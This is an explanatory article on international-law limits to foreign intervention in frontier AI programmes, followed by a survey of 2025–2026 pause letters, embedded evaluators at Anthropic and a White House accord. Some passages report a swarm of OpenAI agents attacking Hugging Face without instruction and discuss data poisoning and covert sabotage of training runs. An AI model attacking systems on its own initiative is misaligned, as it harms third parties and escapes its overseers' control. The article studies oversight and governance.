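# Outside intervention to slow or halt frontier AI development, and the limits set by sovereignty and non-intervention

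## Outside intervention in AI development and the law that limits it

Outside intervention in AI development is an attempt by anyone other than the developer to slow, stop or place conditions on an AI programme. It mostly concerns frontier programmes, in which companies and states try to build general-purpose models at or beyond the current limit of capability. People who want to intervene worry about accidents, misuse, a rival gaining a military lead, or superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) arriving before anyone can control it. The usual reply is that what a country's laboratories build is that country's own business. This is partly a claim about international law, and how far it holds depends on who is intervening and how.

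Cases differ by actor, target, and means, and the law that applies depends largely on the actor. A government that orders a company on its own territory to stop a training run is using ordinary public authority. A foreign state that wants the same result has to respect the other state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory and its legal independence. The rule against intervention covers groups of states as well as single ones, so a coalition gains no extra rights from its numbers. An international body has the powers its members gave it by treaty. The United Nations, for example, may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures to keep the peace. Private groups, such as campaigners or investors, answer mainly to the domestic law of the countries where they operate.

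Companies run most frontier AI programmes. An intervener can target a company or a government, and can reach either one through the other. A foreign measure against a company counts as intervention against its home state only if it is used to coerce that state. The same refusal to sell to a company can therefore be either a commercial matter or a dispute between states.

The means of intervention range from open letters, through conditions on market access and refusals to supply, to sabotage and bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an arrangement near the violent end of this range, in which rival states would preventively sabotage the programme of any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

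### Why compute is the usual point of leverage

Plans to restrain an AI programme from outside tend to target its compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run models. Compute is easier to control than ideas, which researchers can carry across borders, or data, which can be copied almost for free. Chips are physical objects, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them, often tens of thousands, connected in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, which few organisations can afford.

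Few companies can supply the advanced chips used in frontier AI development. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them, and it prints the finest circuits with lithography machines sold only by ASML, a Dutch company. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments can therefore each withhold something that developers abroad need, and the United States already does so through its export controls on advanced chips.

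The leverage works much better on future training than on finished models. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and they fit on ordinary storage. Kurosaki (2026) points out in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that nobody can recall weights once they leave a developer's control. Denying chips to someone who already has the weights and enough hardware to run them achieves little.

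Kurosaki reports that by January 2026 an index from the think tank CNAS had counted nearly 130 national initiatives, in more than 50 countries, to build AI capability independent of foreign control. British policy describes AI computing infrastructure as a critical strategic asset. If outsiders interfere with another country's compute, its government is therefore now likely to treat this as a matter of sovereignty, and not only of a company's property.

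### The two elements of unlawful intervention

The leading authority on unlawful intervention is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, which lawyers usually cite as *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. It also mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations, cut off aid and, on 1 May 1985, stopped trade. Nicaragua sued, and the United States took no part in the hearing on the merits.

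A US reservation about multilateral treaties kept the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they relied on customary international law, the rules that arise when states follow a settled practice because they believe the law requires it. This made the judgment more useful to later lawyers, because custom binds states generally, whatever treaties they have signed.

According to the Court, the principle of non-intervention forbids states to coerce another state on matters which that state may decide freely. An act breaches the principle only if it is coercive and concerns such a matter.

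Lawyers call the matters a state may decide freely its *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain. The Court gave broad examples: a state's political, economic, social and cultural system, and its foreign policy. International rules now cover at least part of almost every subject, so the practical question is whether they leave the state some discretion.

The passage most relevant to AI concerns weapons. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively. The judges declined to assess the complaint because no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. By the same reasoning, a state would seem free to train a large AI model unless a treaty or a general duty already covers the programme. The duty usually cited is the one to prevent serious cross-border harm.

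Lubin reaches a similar view of the law in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025). He examines how the UN Charter, the law of armed conflict and international criminal law treat peacetime preparation for war, including military AI, and finds the regulation limited and insufficient. He regards as a gap what the 1986 judges presented as a freedom, because engineers settle much of how a future war will go years before the fighting starts. Since he is arguing for a change in the law, his article is good evidence that the freedom exists now.

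A state can give up part of this freedom by agreement. The Court saw no obstacle to such a commitment, even on a matter as domestic as holding elections. A government that promised by treaty to cap its training runs would no longer be free to exceed the cap. On one reading, pressure that only held the government to that promise would fall outside the ban on intervention. The objection is that every state would then enforce treaties on its own interpretation of them, and a state that interpreted one wrongly would have coerced another on a matter the other was still free to decide.

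Coercion is harder to define. The Court called it the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. It did not need to, because force and support for armed rebels are coercive under any definition. Mere persuasion, however persistent, is not coercion. Governments have since proposed their own definitions to cover cases between these extremes, mostly in statements about cyber operations. The Netherlands defines coercion as compelling a state to take a course that it would not otherwise voluntarily pursue, but concedes that the definition is not fully settled. Germany insists that the acting state must intend to intervene, because the principle would otherwise be far too broad.

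These formulas contain two mechanisms. In the first, extortion, a state makes a demand and attaches a threat to it. Most lawyers who think about coercion this way hold that the threat alone is enough and need not succeed. Caroline Krass, as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, observed that requiring success would penalise the states that are best at resisting. In the second, the intervening state makes no demand but removes the choice, for instance by tampering with another country's election, and the victim may not know that anything has happened. Whether this second mechanism counts as coercion matters a good deal for AI, because someone who secretly corrupts a training run is unlikely to make a demand.

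A good motive is not a recognised exception. The UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, on which the Court drew, rules out intervention "for any reason whatever". In a Note for the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Wu calls mild interference presented as benevolent "paternalistic interference" and argues that the law should sometimes prohibit it even where nobody threatens force, partly because high-minded reasons often hide self-interested ones. A foreign government that wants to halt a dangerous AI project for everybody's sake, including that of the country running it, is a fair example. The conventional doctrine, which Wu criticises, gives such a government considerable room as long as it uses only political and economic means.

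### What the Court held about rebels, trade and third states

The judges sorted the American measures one by one, and several of them broke more than one rule.

| US measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Mining ports; attacking ports and oil installations | Use of force and breach of sovereignty |
| Arming and training the contras | Use of force, intervention and breach of sovereignty |
| Giving the contras money | Intervention, but not in itself a use of force |
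| Unauthorised flights over Nicaragua | Breach of sovereignty |
| Military manoeuvres near the border | No proven threat of force |
| Ending aid; cutting the sugar import quota by 90 per cent | No breach |
| Trade embargo of 1 May 1985 | No breach of the customary principle; breach of a 1956 treaty |

Nicaragua argued that the United States supported the contra rebels in order to overthrow its government. The International Court of Justice (1986) did not think it had to decide this, because it was enough that the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua on matters it was entitled to decide freely and that the contras themselves sought to overthrow the government. The Court also distinguished arming the rebels, which it treated as a use of force, from funding them, which it treated as unlawful intervention but not force, as the table shows. A state can therefore intervene unlawfully without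 using force. Humanitarian aid remained lawful only if it went to everyone in need, not just to the contras and their dependants.

The judges also found that states had acquired no general right to help an opposition movement whose cause seemed especially worthy. American officials had at times openly justified interventions by citing the target's ideology or level of armaments, but they did so as statements of policy, not as claims about the law. The same distinction would apply to an outsider who says that a foreign AI programme is too dangerous to leave alone.

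The Court ruled on trade in a single sentence, saying it was "unable to regard" the economic measures as a breach of the customary principle. It did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that states disagreed. For years, developing countries had backed General Assembly resolutions against economic pressure, and Western governments had generally opposed them.

The International Court of Justice gave a little more reasoning in the part of its judgment on the 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the United States and Nicaragua. It wrote that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation commits it to. The 1956 treaty was such a commitment. It guaranteed freedom of commerce and required a year's notice of termination, but the United States gave notice only on the day it imposed the embargo.

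Washington's remaining defence was a clause in the 1956 treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The judges contrasted this with the world trade rules of the time, which allowed a state to take action that it "considers necessary". The treaty's wording let a court check for itself whether a measure was needed. The judges were not persuaded that this one was, because Nicaragua's policies had been the same for four years and nobody had shown how they had become a threat in May 1985. A government that refuses to export chips therefore probably does not breach the customary ban on intervention. It may still breach its own trade agreements, and the outcome could depend on whether the security clause says "necessary" or "considers necessary".

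The Court's last relevant holding concerns countermeasures taken on another state's behalf. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses because it responds to another state's earlier breach. The United States said that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador. The Court held that even if this were true, only the victim states could have taken proportionate countermeasures. The United States could not do so as a third state, especially by using force.

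How far this applies to peaceful measures is still disputed. The case concerned force, and the judges stressed that they were deciding only what the case required. States have since imposed sanctions over wrongs against third parties, such as those on Russia over Ukraine, and the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, left the point open when it codified the law of state responsibility in 2001. A coalition that wanted to break its trade obligations to punish an AI programme would first have to show that the target state had breached international law, and then either that the breach had injured the coalition's members or that uninjured states may respond.

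### The dispute over sovereignty

A state violates the rule of non-intervention only if it uses coercion, but it may be able to violate sovereignty without coercion. It therefore matters whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a state can breach or only a background principle from which narrower rules derive.

There is little dispute that a state violates another's sovereignty by physically entering its territory without permission. In the 1986 judgment, the court treated unauthorised overflight as a direct infringement of Nicaragua's territorial sovereignty, without considering whether the flights coerced anyone. It is disputed whether the same rule applies when a state enters another's computer networks remotely.

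Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University, sorts the positions by what each government has to gain. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another's territory is a violation, whatever its effects. The African Union's 55 member states have mostly been targets of such operations. Most Western and like-minded governments accept sovereignty as a rule but require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, as does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty has formed for cyberspace and relies on a broad reading of non-intervention. The United States has said only that a cyber operation may violate international law in certain circumstances. Britain and the United States both run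 large foreign intelligence operations, which a strict rule would make unlawful.

These views would treat the theft of an AI model differently. Suppose one state's hackers copy the weights of another state's best model. The copying does not damage or disable anything, and it does not force any government to change a policy. Under the French and African view, the break-in alone is a violation. Under the Tallinn approach it probably is not, and under the British view the theft is even harder to call a violation.

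Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that the finished model has hidden faults, is a less clear case. Kurosaki cites research finding that as little as 60 dollars would have been enough to poison parts of the datasets behind major models. A supporter of the Tallinn approach can argue that a poisoned model has lost function from the start, but proving this may take months or years, until the fault appears.

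Kurosaki thinks customary law appears to be moving towards the strict view, and that governments which now treat model weights as national security assets will come to want its protection. They do have that incentive, but his prediction goes further than the evidence supports. He concedes that custom does not form by majority vote, and the states with the most capable intelligence services have not changed their stated positions. Still, widespread hacking does not by itself refute a rule of sovereignty, because a state that breaks into foreign systems and denies it, as China and Russia have done, is not claiming a right to do so. The question is open for now, and a legal opinion on covert interference with an AI laboratory will depend heavily on which of these governments asked for it.

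### Force and the responses short of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force, or threaten to use it, against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three situations in which a state may nonetheless use force on another's territory: the territorial state consents, the Security Council authorises force under Chapter VII, or the state using force is defending itself under Article 51 against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Self-defence against a danger that is not yet imminent has much less support.

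An armed attack is a narrower category than a use of force. Under the 1986 judgment, sending armed bands across a border on a large enough scale could be an armed attack, but supplying rebels with weapons could not, though it might well be an unlawful use of force. A state can therefore be subjected to unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. A state that wants to fight on another's behalf needs the victim to declare that it has been attacked and to ask for help. El Salvador made its request public only in August 1984, nearly three years after the American activities began. The Court also found those activities unnecessary, because the rebels' main offensive in El Salvador had failed months before the United States acted.

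Corn and Jensen apply these rules to the rivalry between the United States and China and conclude that Chinese AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack. Training even a very capable model is not an attack on anybody. Their concession on self-defence is more persuasive because they are not trying to protect Chinese laboratories; they argue in the same article that international law leaves room for some cyber sabotage of them.

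The simplest response short of force is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as ending aid, expelling diplomats or breaking off talks. A state needs no legal excuse for retorsion because the act breaks no obligation.

Countermeasures need a legal justification, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles set the conditions. The injured state must first call on the other state to stop. Its response must aim to restore compliance rather than punish, must be proportionate to the injury, and may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. It must end when the breach ends. Countermeasures are lawful only if the other state has committed a breach, and a state that takes them after wrongly judging that there was one acts unlawfully itself. Building a model at home normally breaches no obligation, so opponents of a foreign AI programme are left with retorsion, unless they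 can fit their case within the narrow and contested plea of necessity.

### Laws that reach abroad, and actors whom these rules do not bind

Many outside measures are ordinary domestic laws with foreign effects. International law gives states more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. A state may legislate for everything on its own territory and for its own nationals and companies wherever they are. Many states also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home or threatens their security, and these claims draw more protest when the connection to the state is weaker. But no state may send its police or inspectors into another's territory without that state's consent, a rule that the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

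In practice, this gives a government with a large market influence over developers abroad. It can set conditions for any model sold within its borders, and a foreign developer will either comply or stay out. It can also forbid its own companies to ship chips to a given country. Extending that ban to foreign factories because their chips are made with its technology is more contentious. It cannot enter a foreign data centre without permission to check compliance.

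The rules on intervention and force are duties that states owe one another, so they do not apply directly to private groups, such as protesters outside an AI company's office. A group's conduct counts as a state's only when the state is closely enough involved in it. The International Court of Justice applied a strict test in 1986. Although the contras depended on American money, the Court did not find enough control to treat their abuses as acts of the United States. Similarly, a foreign government that paid for a campaign against an AI company would not become responsible for everything the campaigners did just because it had paid.

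The payment itself would still be the government's own act, subject to the usual test of coercion. Money for the contras failed that test because they were an armed group trying to overthrow a government. Money for leaflets and lawyers is much further from coercion, though the targeted government may well disagree. Courts can also punish campaigners for trespass, sabotage or threats under the criminal law of the country where the acts occur, whatever the campaigners' reasons.

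### One example, from a refused sale to a damaged laboratory

Suppose state B has a laboratory training a very large AI model, and state A thinks the project is reckless. B has signed no treaty that limits AI, so under the reasoning in the 1986 judgment, B is free to decide whether to run the laboratory. That stays true throughout the example, so whether A acts lawfully depends on what A does.

A begins by refusing to sell B any more chips, without making any demand. This is retorsion, and it is the safest of the three steps because a state need not trade with anyone to whom it has not promised trade. If A and B do have a trade agreement, B can sue under it, and A will invoke any security exception it contains. B could argue, more boldly, that coercion includes taking a choice away without making a demand, so A has coerced B, which wants to train its model and now cannot. But A has withheld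 only its own goods. If that counted as coercion, a great many ordinary export decisions would breach international law, and states show no sign of accepting such a theory. B's position improves somewhat if A also threatens other countries to stop them from selling chips to B.

B finds chips elsewhere. A now threatens to cut off B's food imports unless B closes the laboratory. This has the full structure of extortion, because A attaches a threat to a demand about a matter that B may decide freely. The *domaine réservé* element is no longer in serious dispute. The remaining question is whether the threat amounts to coercion, and competent lawyers would disagree about that.

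A's lawyer would begin with the general trade embargo on Nicaragua, which came with open demands for a change of policy. The Court did not regard it as a breach of the customary principle of non-intervention. The United States has also kept up its embargo on Cuba for more than half a century, and states have not generally accepted that it amounts to unlawful intervention. The lawyer would argue that if comprehensive embargoes do not breach the principle, A's conduct does not either.

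B's lawyer would reply that the Court gave no reasons, so the scope of its ruling is unclear, and would quote the Friendly Relations Declaration, under which no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. Western governments have also become more wary of economic pressure now that they sometimes face it themselves. *Two Approaches to Economic Coercion* recounts that G7 leaders called on all countries in May 2023 to refrain from economic coercion, and that six governments, including the American and British, endorsed a joint declaration against it that June. In these texts, the governments express concern and promise cooperation, but they do not say that customary international law forbids the practice. The European Union went further with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it respond with its own measures to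 trade or investment pressure on its sovereign choices.

Whether A's threat counts as coercion might depend on how much B relies on A for food. Some lawyers would ask whether the threat is severe enough to leave B no real choice, and one version of that view requires pressure comparable in scale and effects to a use of force. If B buys a twentieth of its grain from A and can find other sellers, the threat is hard bargaining. If B buys most of its grain from A and would face hunger within months, the case for coercion is strong, and A would also face human rights objections. The share of grain would not matter to a lawyer who thinks that coercion below the level of force covers only what states have specifically agreed on.

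The analysis would change if B had promised by treaty not to train such a model. A would then only be demanding that B comply with the treaty, and B could no longer say that A was interfering with a choice B was free to make. The food threat might still be unlawful on other grounds because of the harm to B's population.

If B refuses and A damages the laboratory with a missile, little disagreement remains. The strike is a use of force within Article 2(4), and A has no consent from B, no Security Council mandate and no armed attack to repel. The strike also violates B's sovereignty and, given the earlier demand, is coercive on any definition. B may take countermeasures, and it may defend itself if the strike is grave enough to be an armed attack.

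If A sends malware that wrecks the cooling system and burns out the chips, most lawyers would still find a breach of sovereignty because the damage is physical. It is less certain that the attack would count as a use of force. Many writers say that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note in their Lieber Institute article that no state has said so.

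The hardest case is one in which A secretly corrupts the training data and the model comes out worse than it should. Corn and Jensen doubt that this would be force. For them, whether it is intervention depends on the outcome A intends, which is easier to prove here than in most covert operations because A demanded the laboratory's closure only a few weeks earlier. On the French and African view of sovereignty, B would not need to prove intent, because unauthorized entry into its systems by A's agents would itself be a breach. On the Tallinn approach, B has to show that its model lost function, which it may be unable to do for years. If B had earlier taken the British position to keep its intelligence services free to do the same to others, it would have to show that the operation was coercive or admit that it had no claim that would justify countermeasures.

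## Public pressure on AI companies and outside evaluators inside them

Private people can sign letters, resign, turn down job offers and publish what they find, but they cannot order a company to stop a training run. Since October 2026, a few of them have also worked at desks inside Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. None of this is intervention in the legal sense, because the rule against intervention binds states.

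### Three letters and what each asked for

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning international prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They want these to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers, who come from groups such as the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, report support from more than 300 prominent individuals and more than 90 organisations. Signatories include Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some AI developers also signed, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and the Chinese company Z.ai.

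Such a broad group could sign partly because the campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI mass surveillance. Many of these bans restrict how people use a model, so a company could comply with them and keep training larger models. The United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, but it doesn't prohibit any activity.

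A month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind a 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is not addressed to any government or company, though only governments could impose a prohibition. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still rejected the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

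The third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, found the agreement among such bitter rivals striking. The request was also modest, since a company can want the option of a collective slowdown without giving up anything today.

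### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

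He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

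His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits a permanent team of outside evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

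Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the laboratories.

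### What an embedded evaluator can do

Evaluators are placed inside companies because outsiders otherwise depend on what a company decides to tell them. Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

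Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October 2026, with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions within narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

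Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier is for groups that receive more information than SecureBio but less than METR, and they can publish without approval.

Anthropic chooses its outside evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that, according to Anthropic, they cannot hold a stake in the company or depend on it for money or operations. It also reports that METR staff on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work. These safeguards are sensible, but a company that chooses its evaluators can still avoid those it expects to be difficult.

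The evaluators have no authority to stop a training run. They can advise against one and publish their concerns, but the company can go ahead anyway. By contrast, the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, Anthropic's favourite comparison, work for an authority that can give the bank orders. The two groups also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and would treat it as a pilot.

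### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to prevent the models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and must make sure that the company fixes any problems found.

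The promises are voluntary. The signatories say only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single testing method. Amodei counts the accord as support for steps similar to his own first one. That is fair up to a point, but an auditor who visits twice a year might satisfy the accord without having the continuous access that METR has. The four layers of control also do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

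### A delayed training run and OpenAI's answer

In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and security, and that no safety incident had forced the decision. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research runs continued. Anthropic will extend the delay if dissatisfied with its progress in January.

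Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study what they have built and slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

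He wants Congress to require much more than this. His outline for a law has five parts:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, would apply before a much more capable model helped to build its successor.
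- Safety requirements would rise with a model's capability.

For the last part, UA.News reports that Amodei considered a cap on the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, but prefers to forbid training or deploying models whose safeguards don't match their abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities could block training and internal use as well as public release. The state would therefore have the power to stop a training run, which METR lacks.

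OpenAI answered within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first test would be whether humans can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures.

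This idea is more radical than Amodei's in one respect, because it allows for a ceiling even on perfectly aligned AI, but it is much less detailed as a plan. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become considerably more capable while its score stayed the same.

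### How much of this outsiders caused

There is little evidence that the letters influenced these decisions. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack, and he treats the 2023 pause proposal as a mistake. He adopted the employees' phrase "pacing the frontier", but he had signed their letter himself, so this hardly shows outsiders influencing a company. The delay, the 14-day rule and the offer of embedded evaluators were Anthropic's own choices, and the offer came more than two weeks before the White House accord.

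Outsiders had more effect through what they found out, because a chief executive can ignore a petition more easily than a break-in at another company. Nolan writes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. METR then investigated the agents' behaviour, and Amodei links to its findings when he describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective".

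METR's contract is the clearest sign that outside evaluators have bargaining power. In the week Anthropic announced its terms, a Reuters report carried by CNA said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. On Wednesday METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. On Thursday Anthropic announced terms without a veto. The talks had already been moving that way, so the publicity may have mattered less than the timing suggests, but evaluators can evidently refuse bad terms when a company wants to benefit from their reputation.

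Amodei describes another, slower kind of pressure. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is his own account of his company's virtues, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

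### The charge that the leaders are protecting their lead

Critics pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of most competitors when they began to talk about slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

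Amodei's own words support part of this. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he pairs it with continued limits on chip exports to China. A Chinese official who concludes that the plan is meant to keep America ahead is right. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, so a slowdown that let China overtake would defeat its own purpose. That is a reason for the bias, but it does not show that the dangers are invented. Chinese institutions are also not uniformly hostile to limits. Besides Z.ai, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the Global Call. For these institutions, a limit that all countries negotiate together is very different from one that an American company designs around an American lead.

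The domestic version of the charge is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. However, a sincere company can still write rules that happen to suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents keep out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it.

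Mynavi News reports that Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups. A company trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay for audits and evaluators, and could less easily afford them than Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. The waiting period, by contrast, would hurt the company with the best model most, because a rival two months behind could use the time to catch up, at least until the rival's own next model had to wait too. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would probably not have proposed one.

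UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real capture is slow and happens mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. This is reassuring only about the public debate. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the question of whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November essay says that states should remain free to go further in most areas. The bill's final wording will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either essay.

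### Whether voluntary promises survive competition

Companies under commercial pressure have a reason to let expensive promises lapse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders probably could not tell if they did. No outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

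Those releases did not break a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. This is a rather weak defence, since such a loose promise is hard to break. There is better evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches acknowledges that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was postponing a training run by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The METR team should also be able to notice if the run starts early, though it could not prevent this.

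OpenAI also accepted what it calls a "real competitive cost" for the sake of caution when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It did not know whether its rivals were applying comparable standards. A company can do this alone once or twice, but if its competitors keep going, each further pause becomes harder to defend to investors and staff.

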